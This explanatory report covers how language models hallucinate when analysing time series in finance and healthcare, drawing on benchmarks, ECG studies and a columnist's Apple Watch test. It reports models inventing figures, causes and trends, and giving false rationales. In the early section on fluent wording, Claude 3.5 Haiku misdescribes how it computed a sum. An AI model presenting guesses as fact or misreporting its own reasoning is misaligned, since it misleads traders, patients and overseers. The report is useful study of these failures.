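# Hallucination in language-model analysis of time series: how to catch fabricated patterns and unsupported causes in finance and healthcare

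## What a time series is, and when a model's account of one is a hallucination

A time series is a set of measurements in order of time, such as the closing price of a share on each trading day, a patient's heart rate each minute, or the voltage that an electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up from the heart many times a second. A series is univariate if it tracks one quantity and multivariate if it tracks several, such as price and trading volume. The measurements may come at even intervals or at irregular ones, as with blood tests, which doctors order as needed. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Time Series Reasoning Requires Rethinking Model Design, Tasks Formulation, and Evaluation*, note that irregular sampling often leaves missing values, which an analyst has to account for. Han, Beyan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models in medical time series analysis*, list brain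 recordings, optical pulse signals and vital signs alongside the ECG as medical time series.

People now give these series to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask what happened and why. The models answer in ordinary prose, most of which relies on a few terms.

A trend is a lasting movement in one direction. For example, a resting heart rate of 62, 63, 65, 66 and 68 over five weeks trends upward. Seasonality is a pattern that repeats at a fixed interval. If a shop's quarterly sales run 20, 22, 21, 35 and then 21, 23, 22, 37, the fourth-quarter peak looks seasonal, though two years of data are too few to be sure. Volatility is the size of the ups and downs, whatever their direction. The prices 100, 101, 100, 99, 100 and the prices 100, 108, 97, 106, 100 both start and end at 100, but the second set is far more volatile. An anomaly is a value, or a stretch of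 values, that you would not expect from the rest of the series, like the 138 in heart rates of 72, 74, 71, 138, 73.

Random walks are behind many false trends. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus an unpredictable step. Suppose a series starts at 100 and each coin toss adds 1 for heads or subtracts 1 for tails. If eight tosses come up H, H, T, H, H, H, T, H, the series reads 101, 102, 101, 102, 103, 104, 103, 104. This looks like an upward trend on a chart, but the ninth toss is still as likely to be tails as heads. Such a result is not unusual, since the chance that eight tosses finish at least 4 points from the start, up or down, is 74 in 256, or about 29%.

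### Why fluent wording is no sign of a calculation

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment of a number. Software first splits the prompt (the instructions and any numbers that come with them) into tokens. The model then computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

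A language model writes "The average was 71.4" by the same procedure as "The patient slept well", and that procedure doesn't require it to add or divide anything first. The sentence looks the same whether the model worked out the average internally, wrote a short program to calculate it, or produced a figure that merely fits the sentence.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it added 36 and 59 by two processes at once, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how, it wrongly said it had carried the 1, the method taught in school textbooks. On a harder task, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes gave an answer and described a calculation that the researchers found no trace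 of. Their method captures only a fraction of what happens inside a model, so the missing trace doesn't quite prove that the calculation never happened, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is now an old model.

Newer models calculate much better, especially when they run code. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve 436 atmospheric-science problems by writing and executing a program, and GPT-5.5 scored 97.6%. In rare cases, all involving smaller models, a model described a calculation that never took place. When they do not run code, even frontier models often fabricate numbers or statistics, according to *TimeSage-MT* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn time-series analysis. Readers can therefore check whether a model computed a figure by looking for the code and its output.

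A model could admit that it has no figure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess instead because of how developers score them. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model asked to explain Thursday's fall in a share price may guess in much the same way.

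### Supported, contradicted, unverifiable

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word "hallucination" from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, through document summarization to its broader use for almost any fluent falsehood. Summarization researchers came to distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot verify. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, illustrate both with the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Answering "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the reference text. Answering "Jane Austen" and adding that she completed the manuscript in 1797 is an extrinsic one because the reference text lacks that detail, though it may well be true.

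For a time series, the source is the series and any context the user supplied, such as units, dates, a news item or a patient's history. A statement is supported if the source shows it is true, contradicted if the source shows it is false, and unverifiable if the source shows neither. Suppose a model receives only five daily closing prices for a share: 50 on Monday, 52 on Tuesday, 51 on Wednesday, 47 on Thursday and 48 on Friday.

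| Statement | Check | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The share ended the week 4% below Monday's close. | (48 − 50) / 50 = −4% | Supported |
| The share rose steadily until Wednesday. | 52 to 51 is a fall | Contradicted |
| The share fell on Thursday after a weak earnings report. | The prices hold no information about earnings | Unverifiable |

In this report, a hallucination is a statement about the series, presented as fact, that the series and the supplied context do not support. This definition covers the second and third rows of the table. Liu and colleagues use a narrower one, counting only statements that are false against the chosen reference and leaving out those whose truth is unknown. The annotation rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for descriptions of images, are stricter and generally count calling a generic tropical beach "a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination,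 even if the beach is in Thailand.

The stricter rule suits time series better, because someone who reads an analysis of five prices will take the earnings report for a finding and may trade on it. Whether such a report exists is a separate question. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) distinguishes hallucination, which concerns whether a response matches the evidence the model was supposed to use, from factuality, which concerns whether it matches the outside world. A tally of errors should still count contradicted and unverifiable statements separately, because a contradicted statement needs correcting, while an unverifiable one needs evidence and may turn out to be true.

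A label also needs a stated period. "The share rose" is supported for Monday to Tuesday but contradicted for Monday to Friday. *TSVer* (Strong and Vlachos, 2025) matches 304 real claims from fact-checking organisations with time series, and uses a fourth label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. One claim, made by Boris Johnson in 2021, was about the British economy and its emissions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used data from 1990 to 2019 and found support for it. The human annotators extended the period to 2020, which includes the pandemic, and reasoned differently. The annotators did not always agree with each other on verdicts, and their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

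The hedged claim "The share seems to have risen steadily until Wednesday" is as wrong as it would be without "seems". Under the rules in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, annotators judge the claim underneath such words, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. Annotators can label the underlying claim first and then ask whether the model presented it as fact. "A weak earnings report is one possible cause, but these prices cannot show it" contains an unverifiable claim but is not a hallucination.

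### Four failures that call for different checks

A label records how a statement compares with the data, but not which check would have exposed the problem. Reviewers can identify that check more easily if they separate four kinds of failure.

The simplest hallucination is a wrong number, such as a false minimum, date, average or percentage. A reader can check it by recalculating. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of written descriptions of time series, tested how often models reported the mean of a series to within 5%. The now dated Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o were right 99% of the time on agricultural series, which averaged 7.5 values, but only about half the time on COVID series, which averaged about 72. The open model QwenVL was right on 12% of the COVID series when it answered directly and 84% when it wrote a program to produce the description.

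Recalculating the figures in a sentence may not expose a fabricated pattern, because every figure may be correct. In one description that Zhou and colleagues reproduce, a model wrote that the death rate in Papua New Guinea "has been increasing since 2017", and gave 6.51 for 2017 and 6.68 for 2021. The rate did end higher than it began, but it fell to 6.40 in 2020, the lowest value of the period. In the subtler case of the coin-toss series, the data support "It went from 100 to 104" but not "It is in an upward trend", although no single value contradicts the second claim. Checking that claim requires a null model, which describes how the data would look if the pattern did not exist.

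A claim that something caused a change in the series is unsupported if it is made without evidence that could show this. Kong and colleagues distinguish explaining a change by its possible causes from demonstrating a causal effect, which requires more evidence. In their example, Netflix shares lost about 15% between early December 2025, when the company announced an $83 billion acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery, and 20 January 2026. To attribute the fall to the deal, an analyst would at least have to separate the deal's effect from movements in the wider market and compare the dates of the news with the dates of the falls. In the five-price example, a news item about weak earnings, dated Wednesday evening, would support "the share fell after the report" but leave "the share fell because of the report" unverifiable.

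The last failure is a right answer with false reasons. Asked whether the share ended the week lower than it began, a model might answer "yes, because it fell every day after Monday". The answer is correct, but the rationale, the written reasoning behind it, is false because the price rose on Tuesday and Friday. Anyone who marks only the answers will miss this error. In *Do Time-Series QA Systems Read the Time Series?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) audited rationales from time-series language models, which have extra training or an added encoder for numerical series. They found that a rationale can agree with the final answer and still misdescribe the numbers or contain an invalid step.

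*CLIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on irregular clinical records, offers a way to count such cases. Models had to cite timestamped evidence for each answer, and an answer counted as faithful only if it was correct and the cited evidence overlapped enough with the reference evidence. Correct answers were far more common than faithful ones in every family of models, which matters because an answer that is right for a false reason gives little ground for trusting the next one.

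### Errors that are not hallucinations

A forecast that turns out wrong is not a hallucination if it was presented as an estimate. If the model projects 49 for next Monday and the share closes at 45, the forecast was poor but contained no false statement about the data. The model does hallucinate if it supports the forecast with a misreading of past prices, or if it states as fact that the price *will* reach 49, which the data cannot establish.

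Omissions are not hallucinations either, though they are common. *ARFBench* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing software failures from monitoring data, attributes 48% of a sample of 50 model errors to misreading the series, which included inventing values and time ranges, 42% to neglecting some of the information supplied, and 10% to not following instructions. A model that overlooks one channel of a heart monitor has made an omission, but it hallucinates if it then writes that all channels were normal when the overlooked one was not.

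Liu and colleagues also don't count poor decisions based on correct facts as hallucinations, so bad investment advice that follows an accurate reading of the prices is a different kind of error. A recording error isn't a hallucination either. If a loose electrode produced the 138 and the model reports 138, the data support the model's statement, and the fault is in the recording. Rounding is harmless within a tolerance that suits the use. The 5% that Zhou and colleagues allowed would be too loose for a share price, since the loss over the whole week in the example was less than 5%.

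Some researchers also use "hallucination" when discussing models that output values instead of text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025), for instance, applies the word to generated values that do not fit the distribution of a reference dataset. Detecting such values is a separate problem that requires different tests.

The checks follow the order in which an analysis is produced. Once the failures and their consequences in finance and healthcare are clear, the first check is the form in which the model receives the series (digits, a chart, an encoder or code), because a model cannot describe values it never received. The second is whether the answer changes when the series does. The next steps are to recalculate each statement, test reported patterns against chance, and ask what evidence a causal claim would need.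 A second model can do part of this work, and Kong and colleagues propose that models use reasoning to find their own errors, but such a checker must also be tested. The last step is to decide which statements to flag and which a person must review.

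## Finance: what models get wrong and what it costs

Financial firms now use language models for many tasks that involve reading prices and accounts. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework for its examiners titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence. The uses it lists include credit decisions, fraud detection, customer service, risk management and market activities. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, gives a similar list in its *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025). Its members most often use generative AI to summarize documents and extract information from them, but the list also includes forecasting, chatbots that answer customers' questions, and "identifying trends, correlations, or anomalies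 in complex datasets".

Each use involves a different kind of time series. Market commentary uses prices and trading volumes, while risk reports use daily gains and losses. Company analysis tracks a few figures over several quarters or years. A personal finance assistant uses a customer's balance and spending. If the customer asks why her balance keeps falling, the assistant may attribute the decline to rising grocery bills even when it has only her balance data.

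Most of the evidence below concerns single figures, because testers can mark a figure right or wrong with little dispute. Explanations of why a share price moved are harder to score, and a later section covers them with other causal claims.

### Asking a model for a share price

Kang and Liu (2023), in *Deficiency of Large Language Models in Finance*, asked models for share prices that anyone can look up. Their 560 questions asked for the highest and lowest prices of 70 shares on each of four dates in 2022. Two small versions of the open model Llama 2 got none exactly right, although its training data covered all four dates. The average error was over $6,300. When asked for the highest price of the share with the ticker CC on 23 May 2022, the chat version answered $149.99, with no sign of doubt. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 declined to answer any of the questions.

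When Kang and Liu put sample questions with correct answers into the prompt, the chat version's average error fell from about $6,380 to $235, but it still got no price exactly right. The samples helped the model produce more realistic share prices but included none of the prices it was asked for. The smaller errors were arguably more dangerous, since a reader is more likely to notice a price that is wrong by thousands of dollars.

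Kang and Liu then had the models write a request to a price database, giving the ticker, the date and the type of price. GPT-4 wrote the correct request every time, and the small Llama 2 models almost always did when given one example to copy.

All these models are long out of date, and an assistant that can search the web or query a database no longer has to recall a price. It can still request the wrong data or misdescribe the result. Kang and Liu scored only the request, so their 100% doesn't measure whether a model describes the price correctly. Suppose a company splits each of its shares into two. The price halves, but nobody loses money because everyone now holds twice as many shares. Prices that aren't adjusted for the split will show a 50% fall, which a model may describe as a crash even though every number it quotes is genuine. A reviewer therefore needs to see the request as well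 as the result.

### Restoring hidden figures in company accounts

Annual reports are closer to time-series analysis because much of their text compares one year with another. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) hid some of the figures in the section of US annual reports where managers discuss their results, then asked models to restore them from the report's tables and the neighbouring sentences. For instance, to complete "revenue increased by ___ in 2024 compared to 2023", a model has to find both years' revenue and compare them. An answer counted as correct if it had the right unit and matched the original after rounding. The main test used 2,406 figures from 453 large companies, with an average of 19 tables per report.

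Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of the figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. The open model Llama 3.3 70B restored 37.0%. All 16 models in the test are now more than a year old, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes models make than to how often current models make them.

The same three leading models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also helped choose the questions. A figure entered the main test only if all three judged that the tables and text were enough to work it out. In a pilot, human experts disagreed with their unanimous judgment on 11 of 287 figures, or nearly 4%. Some of the best models' errors may therefore be on questions that nobody could have answered.

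The pilot also gives the clearest evidence on comparisons over time. Financial experts sorted its 300 figures by hand into those a reader could copy from a table, those that compared one quantity across periods or categories, and those that combined two or more quantities.

| Model | Copied from a table (212 figures) | Compared across periods or categories (58 figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% |
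| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.4% | 70.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.7% | 34.5% |

This drop largely disappears in the main test, but there the models did the sorting themselves, and each figure's label came from the models that had restored it correctly. The human sorting is more trustworthy, though 58 comparisons is a small sample.

One common mistake was giving the right number at the wrong scale, such as "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this error alone would have raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 37.0% to 57.7%. A reader will probably notice a company with a revenue of $150, but the same error does more harm in a time series, where a model that reads one year in thousands and the next in millions will report a false thousandfold change.

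Other mistakes look reasonable. In one report, a fund paid $20.2 million for a 90% interest in a venture, which bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. When the $20.2 million was hidden, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 took 90% of the purchase price and answered $55.9 million, ignoring the mortgage. Gemini 2.5 Pro found in a table that an 18.1% share of the mortgage came to $7.2 million, and calculated the whole mortgage as $39.7 million. It subtracted that from the price to get $22.4 million and took 90% of the remainder, getting the correct $20.2 million. The exact match was partly luck, because the same steps without rounding give $20.1 million.

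### Invented figures after training on financial text

Extra training on financial material, known as fine-tuning, may increase such errors rather than prevent them. Kang and Liu found that when FinMA, a model fine-tuned for finance, explained obscure financial terms, only 26% of the facts in its explanations were correct, compared with 46% for the model its developers started from.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested the idea more directly. They trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 1,000 examples of financial writing, and a second version on the same examples plus 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculations. The original and both trained versions then summarized 240 financial texts, of which 80 came from real annual reports and half contained no absolute amounts. Li and Liu sorted the fabrications in the summaries into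 three levels by what it takes to detect them.

| Level | Example, where the source has no such content | How to detect it | Original model | Trained on financial writing | Also trained on concepts and calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | "USD 1.3 billion" | Search for numbers with a currency sign | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| Covert-explicit | "3.3 billion" | Compare every large number with the source | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% |
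| Covert-implicit | "revenue increased" | Work out what the claim means and compare it with the source | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% |

The percentages are the shares of summaries that the detection software flagged. Most of the flags for the original model are false alarms, triggered by amounts or phrases that the model had copied correctly from the source. The contrast between the models is clearest for texts without absolute amounts, where the original model produced a currency amount for 0.8% of the texts, the version trained on financial writing for 96.7%, and the version with the additional training for 90.0%.

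Many of the fabrications repeated the same few figures. The version trained on calculations put "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the text was about. One source text reported that a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142% but gave no amounts. The version trained on financial writing summarized it as revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and a decline in operating income. It had apparently learned what a financial summary usually contains and invented details to fit.

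Training on calculations improved arithmetic. A version trained on nothing else got 32% of 50 financial calculations right to within 1%, while the original got none. But a model that can calculate a growth rate may still give one when the source has no data for it. To rule out the amount of training as the cause, Li and Liu trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. It produced overt inventions in 64.6% of summaries, compared with 90.8% when training included calculations. The comparison probably overstates the harm done by the calculations, because the version trained on writing alone often repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit, which left less space for inventions.

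Overt inventions were the most frequent kind of hallucination in both trained versions, and both would have failed a strict measure, which looks only for overt inventions. These results don't support Li and Liu's argument that strict measures badly underestimate the problem. Software detects the other two levels much less reliably. On a sample that two people also labelled, it missed 1.1% of the overt inventions, 46.6% of the covert-explicit ones and 45.7% of the covert-implicit ones. The people also found the subtler levels harder. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88 out of 1 for overt inventions but only 0.45 for covert-implicit ones.

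Claims such as "revenue increased" and "debt remained stable" describe a time series. The software accepted such a claim if its key word appeared anywhere in the source, so "debt increased" would pass if the source said that revenue had increased. A firm that screens only for invented amounts could miss a fabricated trend.

The rates come from one small model and 240 summaries of text, and there is no reason to expect the same rates in a large current model. The detection method is easy to try on any model. A tester can supply a batch of unrelated inputs, including some without figures, and look for amounts that recur in the outputs. Li and Liu suggest treating any figure that appears in more than 10% of outputs, regardless of the input, as a warning.

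### What a missed change in volatility costs

These three studies show how often models err but not what the errors cost, because none of them traced the effect of a wrong figure on a trade. A risk report provides a simple case for calculating that cost.

Value at risk is the loss that a position should, with a stated probability, not exceed over a stated period. A position with a one-day 99% value at risk of $233,000 should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100.

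The simplest way to calculate it assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations below the average. Taking volatility as the standard deviation of daily returns, the formula is:

value at risk = 2.326 × daily volatility × size of the position

For a $10 million position with a daily volatility of 1%, this gives 2.326 × 0.01 × $10,000,000, or about $233,000. At 2% volatility, the result is about $465,000.

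If volatility doubles but a model describes it as stable, a risk report that keeps the old 1% will show half the real risk. (Models do miss such shifts, as the section on using a model to check a model describes.) With volatility doubled, a loss of more than $233,000 takes a fall of only 1.16 standard deviations, which happens on about 12% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, the firm should expect about 31 such losses instead of two or three. If its limit for the position is $300,000, the report will also show the position within the limit when the real risk exceeds it.

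Checking the arithmetic may not reveal the error. Suppose a series of 100 daily returns has a volatility of 1% for the first 80 days and 2% for the last 20. Volatility over the whole period is √(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 2²), or about 1.26%, which gives a value at risk of $294,000. The arithmetic is correct, and 1.26% accurately describes the past 100 days, but the firm needs the current volatility, and the data contradict the claim that this is 1.26%.

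Real share prices fall sharply more often than a normal distribution predicts, so both dollar amounts are probably too low. The halving doesn't depend on a normal distribution, because with an average return of zero, value at risk is proportional to volatility for any distribution that keeps its shape as volatility changes.

### What regulators ask of firms that rely on the output

FINRA considers its rules technology-neutral, so they apply to US brokerage firms' use of generative AI as they would to any other tool. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system suited to its business. Rules on communications, record-keeping and fair dealing can also apply. A firm that sends clients a false explanation of why a share fell is responsible for it, whether an analyst or a model wrote the text.

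FINRA defines hallucinations as inaccurate or misleading information that a model presents as fact. An invented cause for Thursday's fall would count as misleading even if nobody could show that it was false. FINRA also suggests that firms test models for accuracy before using them, log prompts and outputs, record which version of the model they used and when, and have people regularly check outputs for errors. These suggestions are not separate requirements, but the logs are particularly useful for time series because a reviewer can recalculate a statement months later only if the firm kept the data that the model received.

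In April 2026, three US agencies, including the OCC, replaced their 2011 guidance for banks on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical and quantitative models, but a footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". The formula behind a value-at-risk figure may therefore fall within the guidance while the language model used to explain the figure to the board does not. Each bank has to determine the controls for tools outside the guidance through its own risk management.

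Even where the guidance applies, it is not enforceable in itself. Examiners will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI, according to an OCC bulletin.

Bank regulators have begun to raise the use of AI in routine examinations, according to a June Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Outside the United States, Singapore's financial regulator published a paper in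 2024 on managing the risks of AI models, which Zhang and colleagues cite.

The OCC's framework of November 2026 fills part of the gap, since it is aimed mainly at generative AI and agents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that the framework does not set new expectations for banks. Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. That ranking is sensible as long as someone checks the drafts. If a trader sizes a position based on a drafted paragraph that calls volatility stable, an error in the paragraph could lead to a trading loss, and the bank should classify the drafting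 tool according to that risk.

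## Healthcare: what models get wrong and what it costs

A standard ECG lasts about ten seconds and has twelve leads, each of which records the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, sometimes for hours. Bedside monitors in intensive care continuously track heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. A glucose sensor under the skin takes a reading every few minutes, and a smartwatch can record steps, pulse and sleep for years.

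Clinicians read most of the hospital time series. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual routine for an ECG, in which software takes the measurements and proposes a diagnosis, and a clinician checks both against the tracing. If a language model writes the report, the clinician can still check it against the tracing. A patient who asks a chatbot about his own pulse usually can't make that check, and his data are worse. Han and colleagues note that consumer devices, worn in everyday life, produce more gaps, movement errors and differences between devices than clinical equipment.

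Research has concentrated on hospital data. Of the 62 studies that Han and colleagues reviewed, 34 used ECGs and 19 used EEGs, while only seven used optical pulse signals and eight used other wearable data. The best-known test of a consumer product appeared in a newspaper column.

### A decade of Apple Watch data

In January 2026 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, tested two new services that read data from fitness trackers, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare. The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran his column, under the title *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*. He gave ChatGPT access to 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and first asked for recommendations and warning signs. The answer was positive about his sleep and activity but advised him to see a doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting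 heart rate.

He then asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity, and ChatGPT gave him an F. When he questioned the grade, ChatGPT described it as a blunt reading of device data alone and said that his medical records would make it more useful. He connected them and asked for a grade from A to F for his cardiovascular health over the decade, and the grade rose to D. When he asked the same question several more times, the grade varied between F and B. Claude first gave him a C, and its grades ranged from C to B− when he repeated the question.

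Fowler's doctor said he did not deserve an F. His risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to prove the chatbot wrong. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute who has long promoted AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless" and said it was "not ready for any medical advice".

The grades relied on measurements that could not support them. ChatGPT gave much weight to VO2 max, the most oxygen a person's body can use during exercise. The watch only estimates this figure, since a proper test requires a treadmill and a mask. Apple says it has validated the estimates, but independent researchers found that they can run low, by 13% on average. Claude graded Fowler's VO2 max D+ and also relied too heavily on the estimate. ChatGPT also emphasized heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which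 Topol considers too imprecise to determine such a grade.

When Fowler had ChatGPT chart his resting heart rate over the decade, he saw large jumps whenever he had bought a new watch. If a watch that reads two beats too low is replaced by one that reads three beats too high, the recorded rate will jump by five beats a minute even though the wearer's heart rate hasn't changed. The data would support the claim that the recorded rate rose, but couldn't confirm that the wearer's actual rate did. Agents that answer questions about wearable data by writing code, which the next section covers, can calculate the jump correctly and still misread it if nobody gives them the dates on which the watch changed.

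ChatGPT also lost track of Fowler's age, sex and some recent vital signs between conversations, and sometimes left out blood tests it had access to. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings in grades, but that ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently each time. It said it was working to make answers more stable before opening the service beyond its waiting list. Anthropic said chatbots' answers inherently vary. Both companies said their products do not replace doctors or provide diagnoses.

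The column covers one man's data, and he did not report how many times he repeated the question, so it can't show how often such errors occur. But a reader can spot the inconsistency without a cardiologist, because the same records cannot justify both an F and a B. Stable grades would not prove the model right, since a model can repeat the same mistake, and Claude's steadier grades relied on some of the same doubtful measurements.

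Other users have been happier. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* compares Fowler's experience with that of Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US agency that runs Medicare, whose daughter has a rare autoimmune disease. A clinical trial had rejected the daughter because of a second illness. According to ChatGPT Health's analysis of her records, she had a milder form of that illness and was probably eligible. The article does not report whether the trial's doctors agreed. The question of her eligibility also depended mainly on written records, which suit a language model better than ten years of pulse readings.

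For wearable data, the larger study is *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which audited 14,922 explanations from three small models, including GPT-5-nano. The models had to explain days on which a college student's sleep, activity or mood departed from that student's own recent pattern. They often described the change correctly but attributed it to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal without evidence. Giving them more data did not reliably help. Telling them to stay within the data reduced the unsupported claims but did not eliminate them.

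Such explanations are easy to accept because they are often plausible. A student who slept badly may have been stressed. A treatment can seem to work because the patient started it at the worst point of an illness, as the section on causal claims explains. Developers don't always check for such errors. *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (2026) describes a wearable-data assistant whose developers did not manually verify its answers because doing so would have taken too much labour and expertise.

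### Medical waveforms compared with share prices and weather

*TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether medical series are harder for models than other kinds. It describes a system in which language models write multiple-choice questions about real datasets and check one another's work. Six models then took the exams, mostly working from charts of the series. Guessing would score 25%.

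| Exam (number of questions) | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-rhythm recordings (197) | 41.6% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Twelve-lead ECGs (151) | 42.4% | 45.0% | 45.7% |
| Intensive-care waveforms (205) | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.0% |
| Share prices (209) | 58.6% | 61.7% | 62.4% |
| Weather (95) | 38.9% | 54.7% | 45.3% |

All three models did best on share prices. They also did better on heart rhythms than on the other medical exams, except for GPT-4o, which scored slightly lower on heart rhythms. On the twelve-lead ECGs and intensive-care waveforms, GPT-5 beat the much older GPT-4o by only three or four points. The small open model Gemma 3 27B scored 51.7% on the ECGs, higher than either GPT model, but with 151 questions the margin of error on each score is about eight points.

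Each exam had its own questions, so part of the gap between fields may come from harder questions rather than harder data. The scores also don't measure hallucination rates, because picking the wrong option out of four doesn't show what a model would have written in a report.

### What models write about ECGs

Two studies from 2026 did examine reports. Jin and colleagues had models interpret 2,381 ECGs and used another language model to grade the results. GPT-5.1-Instant scored 31 out of 100 for diagnostic accuracy and Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, while their own specialized model, ECG-R1, scored 80. The general models covered the expected topics, such as the intervals between beats, but got many of the details wrong. Four cardiologists also rated a sample of the interpretations for freedom from medical errors, giving GPT-5.1-Instant an average of 2.8 out of 5 and ECG-R1 an average of 4.3.

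Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, against their own small, specialized model, LuminaECG. One test covered eleven findings they classed as urgent or critical, which occurred 2,569 times in 4,396 ECGs. Claude reported 9.6% of them, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 5.1%. LuminaECG reported 50.8%, still missing about half.

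Their two published case studies show what the models generated instead. The first patient had atrial fibrillation, in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting regularly, and a block in one of the pathways that carry the electrical signal through the lower chambers. The second had signs of an old heart attack. The table compares the reference reports with those of the open model Qwen3-VL-235B. The PR interval is the time the signal takes to travel from the upper chambers to the lower ones. The QRS duration is the time it takes to spread through the lower chambers, and the QT interval runs from the start of that spread until the lower chambers have recovered.

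| Measurement | First patient, reference | First patient, Qwen | Second patient, reference | Second patient, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 62 | 75 | 65 | 75 |
| PR interval (ms) | Not measurable | 160 | 204 | 160 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 144 | 80 | 98 | 80 |
| QT interval (ms) | 488 | 380 | 434 | 380 |

Qwen gave both patients the same four numbers, all typical of a healthy adult. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini varied at least some of their other figures, but they also reported a PR interval of 160 ms for both patients. The first patient had atrial fibrillation, in which the upper chambers produce no organized signal, so there was no PR interval to measure. All four models wrote that this patient had a normal, or "sinus", rhythm, and all four missed the block.

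Two cases can't show how common this is, but results from the full test of 79,981 ECGs suggest the same pattern. The average error in the PR interval was between 24 and 26 ms for Qwen3-VL-235B and all five commercial models tested. Errors this similar would be unlikely if each model measured the interval with some skill, but expected if they all wrote about 160 ms. The newest commercial models did better on heart rate, with average errors of six to nine beats per minute. Li and Liu's financial models also tended to repeat figures, and the same test would work here, with a reviewer submitting a batch of different ECGs and looking for measurements that never change.

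Gao and colleagues also report that 63–72% of the claims by the GPT, Claude and Qwen models were hallucinated, and that Gemini omitted 64% of findings. They do not explain how they counted hallucinated claims. Gemini's reports shared almost no wording with the reference reports. Its answers may have been cut short or in the wrong format, which could account for part of its omission rate. LuminaECG had an advantage because it was trained on reports built in the same way as the references.

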